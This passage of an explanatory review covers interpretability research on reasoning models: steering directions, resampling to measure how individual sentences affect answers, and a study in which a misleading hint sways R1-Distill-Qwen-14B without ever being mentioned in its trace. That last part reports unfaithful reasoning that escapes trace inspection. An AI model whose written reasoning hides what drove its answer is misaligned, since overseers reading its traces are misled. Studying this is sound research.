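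Stable categories can still be irrelevant to the answer. Venhoff and colleagues point out that an SAE finds directions that explain variation in the activations, which may not be the directions that affect behaviour. They therefore trained a separate steering direction for each category and used these to make an ordinary base model reason more like the corresponding reasoning model. For two models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 77% of the gap in accuracy, against 20% to 28% when they chose the category at random. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model that *Thought Anchors* studied, it closed only 15% to 22%, so there is less evidence that the five categories capture what drives that model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to its training on another model's traces, which may teach kinds of reasoning that the base model lacks.

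### The text and the computation behind it

Resampling gives strong evidence about how the written text affects the answer. All rollouts share the same words up to a given sentence, so the model's activations up to that point are also the same, apart from small numerical differences. The rollouts then diverge because the model chooses its next words partly at random. If the answers change depending on which sentence comes next, the choice of sentence has affected the answer.

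This avoids mistaking correlation for influence. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job candidates. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier research with similar findings, in which reasoning models settled on a decision early and the remaining text had little influence on it.

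A sentence can affect the answer even if the model didn't need it. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tested whether continuing from a point in a trace works better than starting again with the same total amount of computation. It found a point whose value a fresh start couldn't match in only 1 of 178 cases. A planning sentence may therefore raise the chance of success from that point while containing only what the model could soon find again.

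Resampling also doesn't show how the sentence has its effect. The model may use the plan's content, respond to a word such as "Wait", or benefit from the extra tokens, each of which allows more computation. Paraphrasing the sentence or replacing it with filler of the same length could help distinguish these explanations. Resampling also can't show whether the model represented the plan internally before writing it. To test that, researchers would have to change the activations just before the sentence and check whether both the sentence and the later steps change to match.

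Some influences on a model's answer never appear in the trace as a sentence that can be labeled. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 traces that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered: the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint. A category score for these traces would divide the credit among recalled facts, plans and doubts, and give none to the hint.
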